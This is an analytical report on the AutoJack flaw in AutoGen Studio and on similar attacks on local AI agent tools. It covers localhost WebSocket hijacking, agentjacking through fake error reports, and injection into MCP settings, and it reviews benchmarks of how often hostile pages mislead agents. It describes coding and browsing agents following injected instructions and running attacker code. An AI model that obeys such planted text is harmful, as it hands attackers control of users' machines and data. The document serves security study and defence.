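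The missing number matters because many security tools find vulnerable software by comparing installed packages with catalogues of known flaws. In May 2026, two months after the repair, depscope rated AutoGen Studio 0.4.2.2 "safe to use" and listed no known vulnerabilities. That was correct as far as AutoJack is concerned, but without a catalogue entry, such a tool would have no basis for rating 0.4.3.dev2 differently. Microsoft recommends similar tools in its post, including GitHub's Dependabot, which warns developers when their projects depend on software with known flaws.

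Microsoft does not seem to have corrected its statement about PyPI. The Hacker News reported the contrary evidence in June 2026, but the wording in Microsoft's post was still the same in August. Adding the two version numbers to the post would fix the error.

The maintainers could also "yank" the pre-releases on PyPI without writing any new code. A yanked version stays available, but the installer skips it unless a user requests that exact version number. This would not protect anyone who already had a pre-release, but it would keep the installer from choosing one for a developer who had allowed pre-releases without specifying a version.

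## Other reported flaws that let outside content control local AI tools

Microsoft expects AutoJack's pattern to appear in other agent tools. Its June 2026 post defines the pattern by three conditions: a development tool has a powerful control plane on the user's computer; the tool protects that control plane only with an origin check or the assumption that nothing hostile can reach localhost; and the user often runs, on the same computer, an agent that will open any web page.

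Since 2025, security researchers have reported many flaws that let outside content make an AI tool run programs, but few of them meet all three conditions. They can be usefully sorted by what made the dangerous connection: a person's ordinary browser, an agent's browser, or a language model using one of its tools. AutoJack used an agent's browser, so other cases of that kind would be the best evidence for Microsoft's prediction.

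### Attacks through a person's browser

In 2025 two security companies found that a web page could make MCP Inspector, Anthropic's tool for testing MCP servers, start any program. Inspector has a web interface for the developer and a separate proxy that starts the MCP server under test. Tenable watched the traffic between them and saw that the interface sent the proxy the name of a program, and the proxy started that program without requiring a login. Its researchers substituted a harmless command that waits ten seconds, and the proxy ran it.

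The proxy also accepted requests from pages on any site, so a developer who visited a hostile page while running Inspector could have lost control of the machine. Tenable says the attack had "no other prerequisites", which is true only for people already running Inspector. A fair number of people probably were running it, since Tenable counted more than 38,000 downloads a week. Older versions of the proxy also accepted connections from the whole network by default. *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that Oligo Security found copies that anyone on the internet could reach.

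Lumelsky writes that Oligo reported the flaw on 18 April 2025 and learned from Anthropic that another researcher had reported it on 26 March. That researcher was probably Rémy Marot of Tenable, whom the advisory text on GitLab credits. Tenable complains that some of the publicity left out its work.

Anthropic fixed Inspector in version 0.14.1. The proxy now listens only on localhost, accepts requests only from pages at Inspector's own local address, and requires a session token, a random code that it shows the developer when it starts. *CVE-2025-49596 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, rates the flaw's severity at 9.4 out of 10 and classifies it as missing authentication for a critical function, the same category Microsoft later used for AutoGen Studio's login gap.

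That entry is dated 13 June 2025. AutoGen Studio's MCP WebSocket probably entered the source code about a month later, with an origin check but nothing like the token. A repair for a very similar problem was therefore already public, but AutoGen's maintainers left out the part that would have mattered most, because a hostile page can't guess a random token, whatever its origin label is.

Unlike the software in the AutoJack case, Inspector didn't check origins, so an attack needed only a person's browser. An agent's browser would presumably have worked too, but neither company reports testing one.

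The next prominent case, ClawJacked, targeted OpenClaw, an open-source personal AI agent that runs on the user's computer, connects to messaging apps, calendars and files, and can run commands. On 26 February 2026, Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) described how any website the user visited could take over the agent. The site's script connected to OpenClaw's gateway, a WebSocket server on localhost that gives the agent its instructions and stores its settings.

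The gateway did require a password or a long random token. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, Oasis's technical paper, explains how three shortcuts weakened this protection:

- The gateway checked origins only for OpenClaw's own web pages. Its developers assumed that other clients, such as the command-line program, would never run in a browser, but a script could claim to be one of them.
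- The gateway normally allowed ten password attempts a minute, but it placed no limit on attempts from the same computer.
- The gateway approved new devices on the same computer without asking the user.

In Oasis's lab, a browser script tried more than 300 passwords a second, fast enough to get through a list of 10,000 common ones in about half a minute. Once connected, the script could send the agent instructions, read its logs and run commands on other devices the user had linked to the agent, subject to each device's own rules.

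Luz's paper also helps explain how Microsoft's test page could have passed AutoGen Studio's origin check. OpenClaw's gateway decided whether a connection was local from its network address, and a browser on the same computer has a local address no matter whose script it is running. The browser still labelled the connection with the hostile site's origin, but the gateway ignored that label for most types of client. A hostile page therefore inherited a local identity in OpenClaw, much as Microsoft describes for AutoGen Studio. But the check that Microsoft printed from AutoGen Studio's code uses the origin label, which still names the hostile site, so Microsoft's explanation would fit OpenClaw better than AutoGen Studio.

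OpenClaw's maintainers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours of Oasis's report. It applies origin checks and limits on password attempts to all direct browser connections, and no longer silently approves most of them.

Oasis called OpenClaw "trivially vulnerable", and SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Vulnerability Allowed Websites to Hijack AI Agents* repeated its claim that the attack needed no user interaction. The maintainers' advisory, listed in a public database of open-source flaws as OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), calls the problem "serious, but conditional". The user had to open a hostile page, use a password instead of a token, and have chosen a password that an attacker could guess in a reasonable time. The maintainers' description seems more accurate for OpenClaw's users as a whole, but Oasis's alarm was justified for anyone who had picked an ordinary password.

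Luz also found that the result depended on the browser. In early 2026, Safari blocked such connections from secure pages, while Chrome, Edge and most copies of Firefox allowed them without a prompt. The permission prompt planned for Chrome 147 would limit these connections when a person is browsing.

### The right CVE number for ClawJacked

News reports differ on ClawJacked's CVE number. A news article reposted on longform.social gives CVE-2026-25253, but that number belongs to an earlier OpenClaw flaw. According to GitLab, the earlier flaw meant that a crafted link or a hostile site could make the victim's browser send OpenClaw's access token to an attacker, who could then control the gateway. NVD (2026) published the entry for that flaw on 1 February, 25 days before Oasis's announcement, and links it to work by other researchers.

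ClawJacked is CVE-2026-32025. NVD's *CVE-2026-32025 Detail* describes password guessing from a malicious web page and links to an advisory in which the maintainers thank a user named "luz-oasis". NVD published the entry on 19 March, three weeks after Oasis's announcement, so early reporters could not find it there and may have picked the nearest match instead.

In March the maintainers also disclosed a flaw, recorded as OSV's *GHSA-5wcw-8jjv-m286* (2026), that let untrusted websites gain administrator access when OpenClaw relied on a separate proxy program to check logins. That made three flaws in six weeks that let an outsider into the same gateway through a person's browser. The mistake is evidently easy to repeat, though a very popular new product also attracts many people looking for mistakes.

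### MCP tools that start whatever program they are given

In *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (2026), the security software company OX Security argued that the underlying problem lies in MCP. The paper concerns the ready-made code that Anthropic provides for developers using the protocol. When an application gives this code the name of a program to run as a local MCP server, the code starts the program without checking that it is an MCP server. AutoGen Studio handled program names the same way.

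OX asked Anthropic to restrict what the code would start. Anthropic declined and called the behaviour "expected". OX says Anthropic considers the design a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking what they pass to it. OX reports similar replies from other companies and projects. Some said their products exist to let users run code, and some said they run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage.

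ARMO, another security company, accepts that OX's research is real but objects to the emphasis on MCP, which it sees as the most newsworthy example of an old pattern. Developers' machines have run commands from configuration files for years, for instance when someone opens a project folder or installs a package.

Anthropic has a good point, because a function for starting local programs has to start programs, and it becomes dangerous only when an application lets an untrusted person choose which program to start. But the argument that developers can prevent this themselves is weaker, because Anthropic's own developers failed to do so in MCP Inspector, and OX's list of affected products shows that many others failed too.

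The size of the problem is harder to judge. OX mentions more than 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable instances. The download figure presumably includes many applications in which only the owner can choose the program, and these are not open to this attack from outside. OX's direct evidence is smaller and more convincing. Its researchers ran commands on six live platforms, and their reports led to at least ten CVE numbers. (OX's summary gives Bisheng and Jaaz the same number, CVE-2026-33224. Its full advisory gives Jaaz CVE-2026-30616.)

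OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes flaws in 17 products. In 15 of them, the attacker submits harmful settings directly to the product, sometimes after logging in. The developers of two of the 15, Upsonic and Flowise, had restricted users to an allowlist of programs, but OX got past the restriction because some of the permitted programs could start others. The 15 cases show that AutoGen Studio's failure to restrict which programs could be run was a common mistake, but they aren't evidence that localhost is unsafe, because the attacker needs no help from a browser or an agent on the victim's computer.

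A flaw in GPT Researcher, an open-source agent that gathers information and writes reports, is much closer to AutoJack. If a user opened a hostile page, the page could use GPT Researcher's MCP settings to run a command on the user's computer without logging in. OX listed the flaw, CVE-2025-65720, as reported but not patched, and present in the latest version at the time. The advisory describes a victim opening the page, which suggests an ordinary browser. If the agent could also trigger the attack by opening the page itself, the case would match AutoJack almost exactly, but OX does not report testing this.

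### Attacks through an agent's browser

The reported flaws most similar to AutoJack's use of an agent's browser are also in OpenClaw. Its agents can control a browser through the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), an interface that lets another program open pages, click on page elements and read the results. A CDP service on localhost is therefore a control plane for the browser.

On 17 April 2026, GitLab's advisory database added a flaw that let OpenClaw's functions for interacting with web pages reach a local CDP service and read files through it. The title of GitLab's *GHSA-qmwg-qprg-3j38* (2026) includes the phrase "regain file reads", so the flaw probably bypassed a block the maintainers had already placed on file access. GitLab links the entry to a code change in OpenClaw.

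This flaw resembles AutoJack in that browser automation on the user's machine reached a powerful local service that should have been off limits. But GitLab's one-sentence summary leaves open whether a hostile page could do this alone or whether someone had to give OpenClaw the instructions. The attacker gained access to files, which can be very damaging but is less serious than being able to run a program.

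Two more disclosures followed in July. Bluedot's *Finding a High-Severity Browser Security Issue in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that OpenClaw, when locating a browser to control, could accept a WebSocket address that its own rules should have blocked. The published advisory rated the flaw 8.5 out of 10. GitLab's *GHSA-hcm3-8f6r-6xwg* (2026) reports that someone able to refer to an already open tab showing a blocked private-network address could use the tab again without OpenClaw reapplying its rules.

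In both July cases, OpenClaw already restricted which addresses its browser could reach, but the researchers found gaps in those rules. AutoGen Studio's developers, by contrast, had not foreseen commands from an agent's browser. The OpenClaw cases therefore suggest that a boundary around an agent's browser is hard to enforce even for developers who have thought of it. The researchers did not show a web page starting a program in either case, and the maintainers say the tab flaw does not affect OpenClaw's general policy of trusting logged-in users.

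### Attacks through the model

In the remaining cases, the attacker's text reaches a language model, which then sends harmful input to a tool. These attacks don't need a script to connect to localhost, but they work only if the model acts on the text.

In May 2026 Microsoft described two such flaws in its Semantic Kernel toolkit. For the first, CVE-2026-26030, the researchers built an agent that searched for hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model passed the city's name to a search tool, which inserted it into a line of Python code and ran that line. An attacker who could influence the model could therefore make it send code instead of a city name.

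Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this and blocked a list of dangerous terms. The researchers found useful terms missing from the list and opened the calculator with a single prompt. Version 1.39.4 of the Python package fixes the flaw by permitting only operations known to be safe. The flaw affected only agents that searched one particular in-memory store using its default filter.

The second flaw, CVE-2026-25592, was in the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, which lets an agent run code in a sandbox in Microsoft's cloud. A helper function copied files from the sandbox to the computer running the agent, and a developer had accidentally included it among the tools the model could use. With the right instructions, the model could create a harmful program in the sandbox and copy it to a folder whose programs Windows runs when the user signs in. In version 1.71.0, Microsoft removed the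 function from the model's tools and restricted where it could save files.

Both flaws resemble AutoJack mainly because each involved a confused deputy. Neither involved an origin check or a service on localhost. Microsoft wrote in May that it had found structurally similar flaws in other companies' agent frameworks and would describe them later in the series. Details of those flaws would test Microsoft's prediction better than another flaw in a Microsoft product would.

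A flaw in Windsurf, an AI code editor in OX's advisory, more closely resembles AutoJack. When Windsurf processed a hostile web page, text in it could get the model to change the editor's MCP settings, and Windsurf then started the program named there without asking the user. OX reported this as CVE-2026-30615. Both attacks begin with a web page and end with an MCP tool starting a program, but in Windsurf the model edits a settings file, while in AutoJack a script opens a connection.

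OX found related behaviour in Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, but these tools required the user's approval at least once, so they did not count as vulnerable by their makers' standards. OX points out that a user may approve such a change without knowing what it does, though the prompt still gives a careful user some chance to stop the attack.

### Agentjacking and its numbers

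Nine days before Microsoft's post on AutoJack, Tenet Security published *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), which introduced an attack called "agentjacking". The attack exploits Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Websites that use Sentry include a public key in their code so that visitors' browsers can report crashes. Anyone can copy the key and send a false report.

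Tenet's researchers wrote reports that appeared to contain Sentry's own advice on fixing an error. When a developer asked a coding agent to deal with recent errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server and ran the recommended command. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, the command downloaded and ran a test package that Tenet controlled, and the technique worked with Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* adds that agents ran the code even when instructed to ignore it.

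Tenet reported that more than 100 agents had acted on its false reports. It also reported that 2,388 organisations were exposed, meaning that it could find their public Sentry keys. Such an organisation is at risk only if its developers also connect a coding agent to Sentry, ask it to fix errors and let it run commands.

The number of agents is a more relevant measure. If 100 agents each belonged to a different organisation, they would represent about 4% of the 2,388 organisations. This is a rough guide, because Tenet may not have sent test reports to all of them.

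Sentry can't easily fix this because it has to accept error reports from strangers' browsers. Tenet Security says the underlying flaw is in the models, which can't distinguish the data they read from instructions, and that a patch can't remove it. AutoJack was much easier to fix because AutoGen's maintainers could change how one WebSocket worked.

In August 2026 Tenet extended the attack under the name "ghostjacking". In one version, SecurityWeek reports, a false error report reached Seer, Sentry's AI agent, which presented the attacker's fix as its own. A coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. Tenet had used a second AI agent to develop the attack, in a laboratory test with two separate AI sessions. Each refusal by the target gave the attacking agent clues about what wording the target would accept. Tenet also found a flaw in Claude Desktop that could send a user's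 data to an outside server. Anthropic fixed it without issuing a CVE number.

Infosecurity Magazine's *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* repeats Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. The figure deserves the same caution as the 2,388, because a company can meet one condition for an attack without meeting the others. Tenet's test does not show that agents at half of these companies would run the code.

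### How well the cases fit Microsoft's prediction

The table compares the main cases with Microsoft's three conditions. "Unclear" means that the published description does not settle the point.

| Case | What made the connection | Powerful local control plane | Reliance on localhost or origins | An agent opened the hostile page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJack | Agent's browser | Yes | Yes | Yes |
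| MCP Inspector | Person's browser | Yes | Yes | No |
| ClawJacked | Person's browser | Yes | Partly, with a password | No |
| GPT Researcher | Probably a person's browser | Yes | Apparently | Unclear |
| OpenClaw file access, April 2026 | Agent's browser | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Windsurf | Model, through a settings file | No | No | Yes |
| Semantic Kernel | Model, through a tool | No | No | No |
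| Agentjacking | Model, through a tool | No | No | No |

The MCP Inspector, ClawJacked and GPT Researcher cases strongly support part of the prediction. The developers of the affected tools, working independently, each gave a local service considerable power but protected it too weakly against web pages. However, two of these cases were public months before Microsoft's post, so they show that the pattern already existed and can't count as the prediction coming true.

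A browsing agent on the same machine would probably have made these flaws more dangerous. A developer who avoids suspicious sites might still let an agent open hundreds of unfamiliar pages. Inspector ignored origins, and OpenClaw's gateway ignored them for most types of client, so a page in an agent's browser should have been able to connect as easily as one in a person's browser.

Microsoft also makes a stronger claim, though, that an origin check adequate for a person's browser fails for an agent's. None of the other cases demonstrates this. A demonstration would have to show a local service refusing a page in an ordinary browser but accepting the same page from an agent's browser. The OpenClaw flaws of April and July come closest, but they concern gaps in rules about which services and addresses the browser could use. The only evidence for the claim is still Microsoft's own demonstration,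 with its unexplained origin.

Like AutoJack, the Semantic Kernel and agentjacking attacks run a program on someone's computer without permission, but they use a different method. If every such flaw counted as a recurrence of the pattern, Microsoft's prediction could hardly be wrong. The Windsurf attack is a borderline case because it starts with an agent reading a web page. But a stricter origin check or a login on a local service would not have stopped it, since the model already had permission to edit the settings.

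### Why these reports can't show how common the problem is

Researchers have good reasons to examine popular products, and OpenClaw was an obvious choice after it gained more than 100,000 GitHub stars in five days. Its long list of flaws may mean that its developers were unusually careless, or only that more people looked for flaws. A similar tool may have no reported flaws because it is secure or because nobody has tested it.

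Most of the finders also sell products that their reports make more attractive. Oasis ends its account of ClawJacked by recommending its own product for managing agents' access, OX announces new detection features alongside its findings, and Microsoft recommends its Defender products. The maintainers' fixes and the official records confirm the important flaws, so the commercial interest matters more for claims that outsiders can't easily check, such as OX's figure of 200,000 instances or Tenet's figure of half the Fortune 500.

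Counting the reports would not give a reliable total of flaws. Some flaws are reported more than once. Tenable and Oligo both publicised the MCP Inspector flaw, and OX later listed it as another example of its own finding. Other flaws, including AutoJack and the Claude Desktop flaw, appear to have no CVE number, and OX has withheld the names of three products. Severity scores add little precision, since those for ClawJacked range from 5.7 to 7.5 out of 10 in official records.

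Nobody publishes a count of the tools that researchers tested and found sound, which is the biggest gap in the evidence. Finding five vulnerable tools would be much more alarming if researchers had tested six than if they had tested 500. To estimate the rate of vulnerable tools, researchers would have to choose tools by a fixed rule before testing, such as the 50 most downloaded agent tools with a service on localhost, and then report every result.

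## Experiments on how often hostile web pages mislead AI agents

Researchers who test prompt injection can publish success rates because they choose their tasks in advance and count both failures and successes. Their results matter when an attacker uses planted text to steer an agent to a hostile page, or to make a code-running agent do the attacker's work. They don't apply to AutoJack when the user asks for the hostile page, as in Microsoft's demonstration.

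Even for planted text, most experiments measure whether an agent obeys hostile instructions on a page it has been given. An AutoJack attacker only needs the agent to open one more page. If the agent opened that page, recognised the instructions there as hostile and refused them all, most experiments would count this as successful resistance, even though the page's script would already have run.

### Two experiments with very different results

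In *BrowseSafe++*, researchers from the AI company Perplexity and two American universities tested seven models as browsing agents on 1,024 tasks (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Each task paired an attacker's goal with a page containing an injection, in most cases taken from a live website. Software checked whether the agent's answer, or the state of its simulated environment, met that goal.

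When the researchers used the injections as they found them, the attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of the 1,024 tasks, from five against GPT-5.5 to 41 against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The researchers then let an automated attacker revise the text after each failure, for up to 64 attempts. The success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.81% and 95.41% against the other five models.

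These totals combine two kinds of harm. The published percentages imply that in roughly 70% of tasks the attacker wanted only to change the agent's answer. These attacks succeeded in 40.57% of cases against Sonnet 5 and 81.43% against GPT-5.5. When the attacker wanted the agent to change something in an application, the success rates were lower, at 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5.

Neither rate separately measures the step that AutoJack depends on, which is opening a page. Browsing agents do this constantly, usually with no visible consequences, so a model may well be more likely to follow a hostile instruction to open a page than one to take other actions, such as sending a message or making a payment.

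*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Saban handwrote attacks based on descriptions in earlier papers and tried them on eight mock websites, including a bank, a shop and an email service. Planted markers, such as made-up web addresses, showed whether an agent had carried out the attacker's goal.

The study includes 793 trials, but 564 of them used simple tasks and two older models. The main result comes from 140 trials of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on multi-step tasks, in which no attack succeeded. The 95% confidence interval for the attack success rate extends up to 2.60%. Saban excluded a banking task because its correct answer changed partway through the experiment. Including it would give two successful attacks in 158 trials.

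Saban also varied the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. Sonnet 4.6 resisted even when they told it to follow any notices it saw on a page, which suggests that the resistance came from its training. This part of the study had only 24 trials across four sets of instructions. An automated attacker that could make up to five attempts per task also failed in all 100 trials.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Sonnet 5 followed 2.05% of Chen and colleagues' unrevised injections, a rate within the margin of error of Saban's result for the slightly older Sonnet 4.6. Rates were high only when an attacker could try up to 64 times and learn from each failure. Saban accepts that a stronger automated attacker might succeed.

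A recent model will probably ignore most injections it encounters by chance, but an attacker who can practise on the same model is much more likely to succeed. AutoGen's browsing agent is public, so an attacker could practise on a private copy, but would have to guess which model the victim had connected to it.

The models did much worse in Saban's tests of coding agents. Saban planted attacks in skill files, documents that teach an agent to do a particular job. Averaged across methods, the attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 66.8% against GPT-5.4, and one method worked on Sonnet 4.6 in all 40 trials. Skill files are supposed to contain instructions, so an agent has more reason to obey them than to obey a web page. Still, good results in a browser don't guarantee good results for an agent that runs code, as Tenet's agentjacking test also suggests.

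### Willingness to open unfamiliar pages

*MalURLBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to testing the step AutoJack needs. It tested whether 12 popular language models would accept web addresses that led to malicious sites but were disguised as harmless. Its 61,845 attack instances cover ten scenarios and seven categories of real malicious website. The models struggled to spot the more elaborate disguises.

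This result is relevant even when the user supplies the address, because an agent that could recognise a dangerous address could refuse to open it. But an AutoJack attacker might not need to disguise the address, since a newly registered site with an ordinary name would give the model little reason for suspicion. A tool for summarising web pages is also of little use if it refuses every site it doesn't know.

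Saban provides a small amount of more direct evidence by repeating part of an earlier experiment on recent models. In five of 20 trials (25%) with hostile text in a page's content, the agent started to do what the attacker wanted. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 9% to 49%. The agent mostly headed for a site where the attacker hoped to collect data, and login pages in the test setup limited how far it got. In an AutoJack attack, reaching the site could be enough.

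OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a related test. OpenAI gave agents a browsing task in an environment with a simulated message board, where planted posts encouraged them to take actions such as disclosing private information. Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of trials, as OpenAI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with it in 84% of trials and followed the posts' instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions.

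The 0% figure for Astra is the important one for most purposes, but the 27% matters more for AutoJack because a script on the board could have run whether or not the model obeyed the posts. Neither figure is a rate for everyday use, since OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour.

### What developers publish about current models

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published figure for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. In late November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed safety documents for several GPT-6 models but not for GPT-6.2 Astra. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated on 13 October, but none for Gemini 4 Carbon or Neon. The closest available figures for Claude Fable and GPT Astra are for the earlier versions Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra.

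The Fable 5.1 figures come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September. Anthropic tested the model in 110 simulated browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Professional testers had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent was certain to encounter the hostile text. Software checked whether each attack had worked.

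Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts (2.64%) succeeded, spread across ten of the 110 scenarios. With "auto mode", which screens both the text the agent receives and the actions it tries to take, no attack succeeded. However, zero successes in 110 scenarios is statistically consistent with attacks working in up to about 3% of similar scenarios.

The 2.64% figure partly reflects the performance of older Claude models. When Anthropic's filters for dangerous cyber and biology requests block a request to Fable 5.1, an older Claude model answers instead, and 21 of the 29 successful attacks came in sessions where this had happened.

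Auto mode is a feature of Anthropic's own products. A developer who connected Claude to a browsing agent built with AutoGen would presumably not have it, so the rate without safeguards is probably the better guide to Microsoft's scenario.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of the injections in its automated tests, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which makes Astra's failure rate about an eighteenth of Sol's. OpenAI had used the same kind of automated attacker to train Astra, which may have made the test easier for it. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautioned about Sol's figure that a success rate in a test environment is not the probability of a real breach.

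According to VentureBeat, Google's documentation for Gemini 3 discussed prompt injection under mitigations but gave no success rate. Outsiders have tested some older Gemini models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen and colleagues' automated attacker succeeded against that model on 92.87% of tasks.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

Results for the same model can differ greatly between tests. The table shows published figures for Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's figures are for the model with extended reasoning and without safeguards against prompt injection.

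| Test | Attempts per task | Attacker | Successful attempts | Tasks with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, original text | 1 | Fixed | 2.05% | 2.05% |
| Chen and colleagues, revised text | Up to 64 | Learns from each failure | Not comparable | 30.66% |
| Anthropic, browser | 10 | Fixed, developed against an older model | 0.28% | 2 of 110 |
| Anthropic, controlling a desktop | 200 | Trained on the same tasks | 2.25% | 4 of 14 |
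| Anthropic, coding | 200 | Trained on the same tasks | 0.3% | 7 of 40 |
| Anthropic, coding, stronger attacker | 200 | Trained for longer on the same tasks | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

The reported success rate of attacks on Sonnet 5 depends heavily on how it is measured. In a browser, a fixed attacker succeeded in 0.28% of single attempts. In a coding test, a specially trained attacker succeeded at least once in 200 attempts on 90% of tasks. Anthropic calls the coding setting highly permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the details of their target's setup and each further attempt makes detection more likely.

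The definition of success can matter as much. In a separate part of their study, Chen and colleagues had another model judge whether an agent's response or actions had followed the injection. By that standard, Sonnet 5 followed at least 19.74% of the injections, almost ten times the 2.05% in the table. The looser definition is probably the main reason for the difference, although the two parts also used different samples of pages. Sonnet 5 had correctly identified the injections in that 19.74% as attacks when the researchers asked it only to classify the pages.

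Developers also report their results in different forms. VentureBeat gives the example of OpenAI's 0.963 for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's number is the share of known attacks that the model resisted, while Anthropic's is the share of attempts that succeeded when the attacker adapted as it went. OpenAI's result is equivalent to a failure rate of 3.7%, but the two failure rates come from very different tests.

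The closest to a fair comparison between companies is a test by the security firm Gray Swan, which selected attacks from its public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks' estimated success rate was 1.0% against Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic, and 8.5% against GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI. Both companies used about 1,800 attacks. OpenAI tested a version with safeguards, while Anthropic turned off its specific protections against prompt injection, so those protections can't explain Fable 5.1's lower rate. Fable 5.1 was probably more resistant to these attacks, but they covered coding, the use of other tools and control of a desktop, with no separate category for web browsing.

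Even this test changes over time. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts, but Anthropic's September card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. Anthropic had by then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports.

### How a low rate adds up

A browsing agent may read thousands of pages, so even a very low rate can matter. Suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of obeying each injection it reads, which is close to the 0.49% that Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 with unrevised text. Its chance of resisting one injection is then 0.995. If the injections are independent, its chance of resisting all of *n* injections is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times, and its chance of obeying at least one is

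1 − 0.995ⁿ

This gives 39% after 100 injections and 92% after 500. The chance passes one half at the 139th.

These numbers cover only pages that contain an injection, and most pages don't. If, for illustration, one page in 1,000 contained an injection, the agent would have to read about 100,000 pages to reach the same 39%.

The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, and the published results show that this can be badly wrong. If each attempt had an independent 2.64% chance of success, ten attempts per scenario would have produced at least one success in about 26 of Anthropic's 110 browser scenarios. Only ten scenarios had a success, because the successes were concentrated in a few scenarios and every attempt failed in most of the others.

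VentureBeat reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a desktop without safeguards. A single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would be almost certain to succeed, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk, because attackers learn from failed attempts. If each attempt against GPT-5.5 had an independent 0.49% chance of success, 64 attempts would produce at least one success on about 27% of tasks. Chen and colleagues' attacker, which revised its text after every failure, succeeded on 65%.

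An agent browsing the web would probably meet a mix of these situations. Many injections are probably copies of one another, and an agent that ignores the first copy will probably ignore most of the rest. If all 500 injections in the example had the same wording, the real risk could be far below 92%.

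## Whether anyone has been attacked this way

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly reported a real AutoJack attack. The Hacker News wrote in June that Microsoft presented its work as research and "reported no exploitation in the wild". That seems more likely to mean that Microsoft simply didn't mention any attacks than that it looked for them and found none, because its post doesn't say that the researchers searched customers' records.

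Few attacks are likely. Probably only hundreds or low thousands of people ran the vulnerable code. Until the fix in March 2026, an attacker would have had to discover the weaknesses independently. After it, the remaining targets were people who had an old copy or a pre-release and also ran a browsing agent on the same machine. Most criminals could find easier victims, though a developer's access keys might still attract someone targeting a particular company.

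### What Microsoft's log searches could find

Microsoft published three searches that customers of its Defender security products can run. These products record the programs a computer starts and the addresses it contacts.

The first search looks for cases in which AutoGen Studio started any of 12 Windows programs, mostly command shells, download tools and system utilities. The calculator isn't one of them, so this search would have missed Microsoft's demonstration. A match wouldn't prove an attack, because AutoGen Studio's normal work includes starting MCP servers and running agents' code, and either could involve a command shell.

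The second search looks for connections to the MCP WebSocket that include a program's launch settings. This is closer to the attack, but in the vulnerable version AutoGen Studio's own interface presumably sent its settings the same way, so an investigator would need to know whether the connection came from the developer's browser or the agent's. Microsoft says this search works best with a sensor that can detect WebSocket requests within the computer. A connection to localhost never leaves the machine, so the monitoring many organisations do of traffic between machines would miss it.

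The third looks for automated browsers that contacted outside websites. Browsing agents do this routinely, so a match shows only that an attack could have happened.

As published, all three searches cover the previous 30 days. A company that ran them on 18 June, the day of Microsoft's post, would have seen records only from 19 May onward, more than two months after the repair. Microsoft tells users to adjust the time range, but this helps only if the older records still exist. It also says coverage depends on a customer's licence, settings and data collection. A developer experimenting on a personal laptop may have no such records.

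How much a clean search should reassure a company depends on how likely the records were to reveal an attack. If *p* is the probability of an attack before the search and *d* is the probability that the search would detect one, the probability of an attack after finding nothing is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

Suppose, for illustration, that a company puts the chance that it has been attacked at 5% before checking its records. If the records would show an attack 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If they would show one only 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers it to about 4%.

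Microsoft advises treating a computer as potentially compromised if a search finds a match from a time when AutoGen Studio was running alongside an agent that browses the web or runs code. This is a sensible precaution, but the number of matches would not show how many people had been attacked.

### How the story changed in retelling

TechRadar's present-tense headline didn't match its article, which said Microsoft had reported the problem before it reached regular users. The article also said the agent was instructed to download and run malicious code, but in Microsoft's demonstration the agent only opened a page.

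*Попросил нейросеть почитать статью — остался без паролей* (Antipov, 2026), a headline published in Russia, means roughly "Asked a neural network to read an article, ended up without passwords". It reads as if this had happened to a user, but Microsoft's researchers had only opened a calculator. An attacker who could run programs under a developer's account might well steal passwords.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, wrongly said in a note that a developer's own browser could trigger the attack. Microsoft says the origin check prevents this. The error matters because many more people browse the web themselves than run a browsing agent beside AutoGen Studio. The note's description would have fit MCP Inspector, which did not check origins.

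BleepingComputer's headline, *Microsoft fixes AutoGen Studio flaw that enabled code execution*, was more accurate because it began with the fix and did not suggest that attacks were under way.

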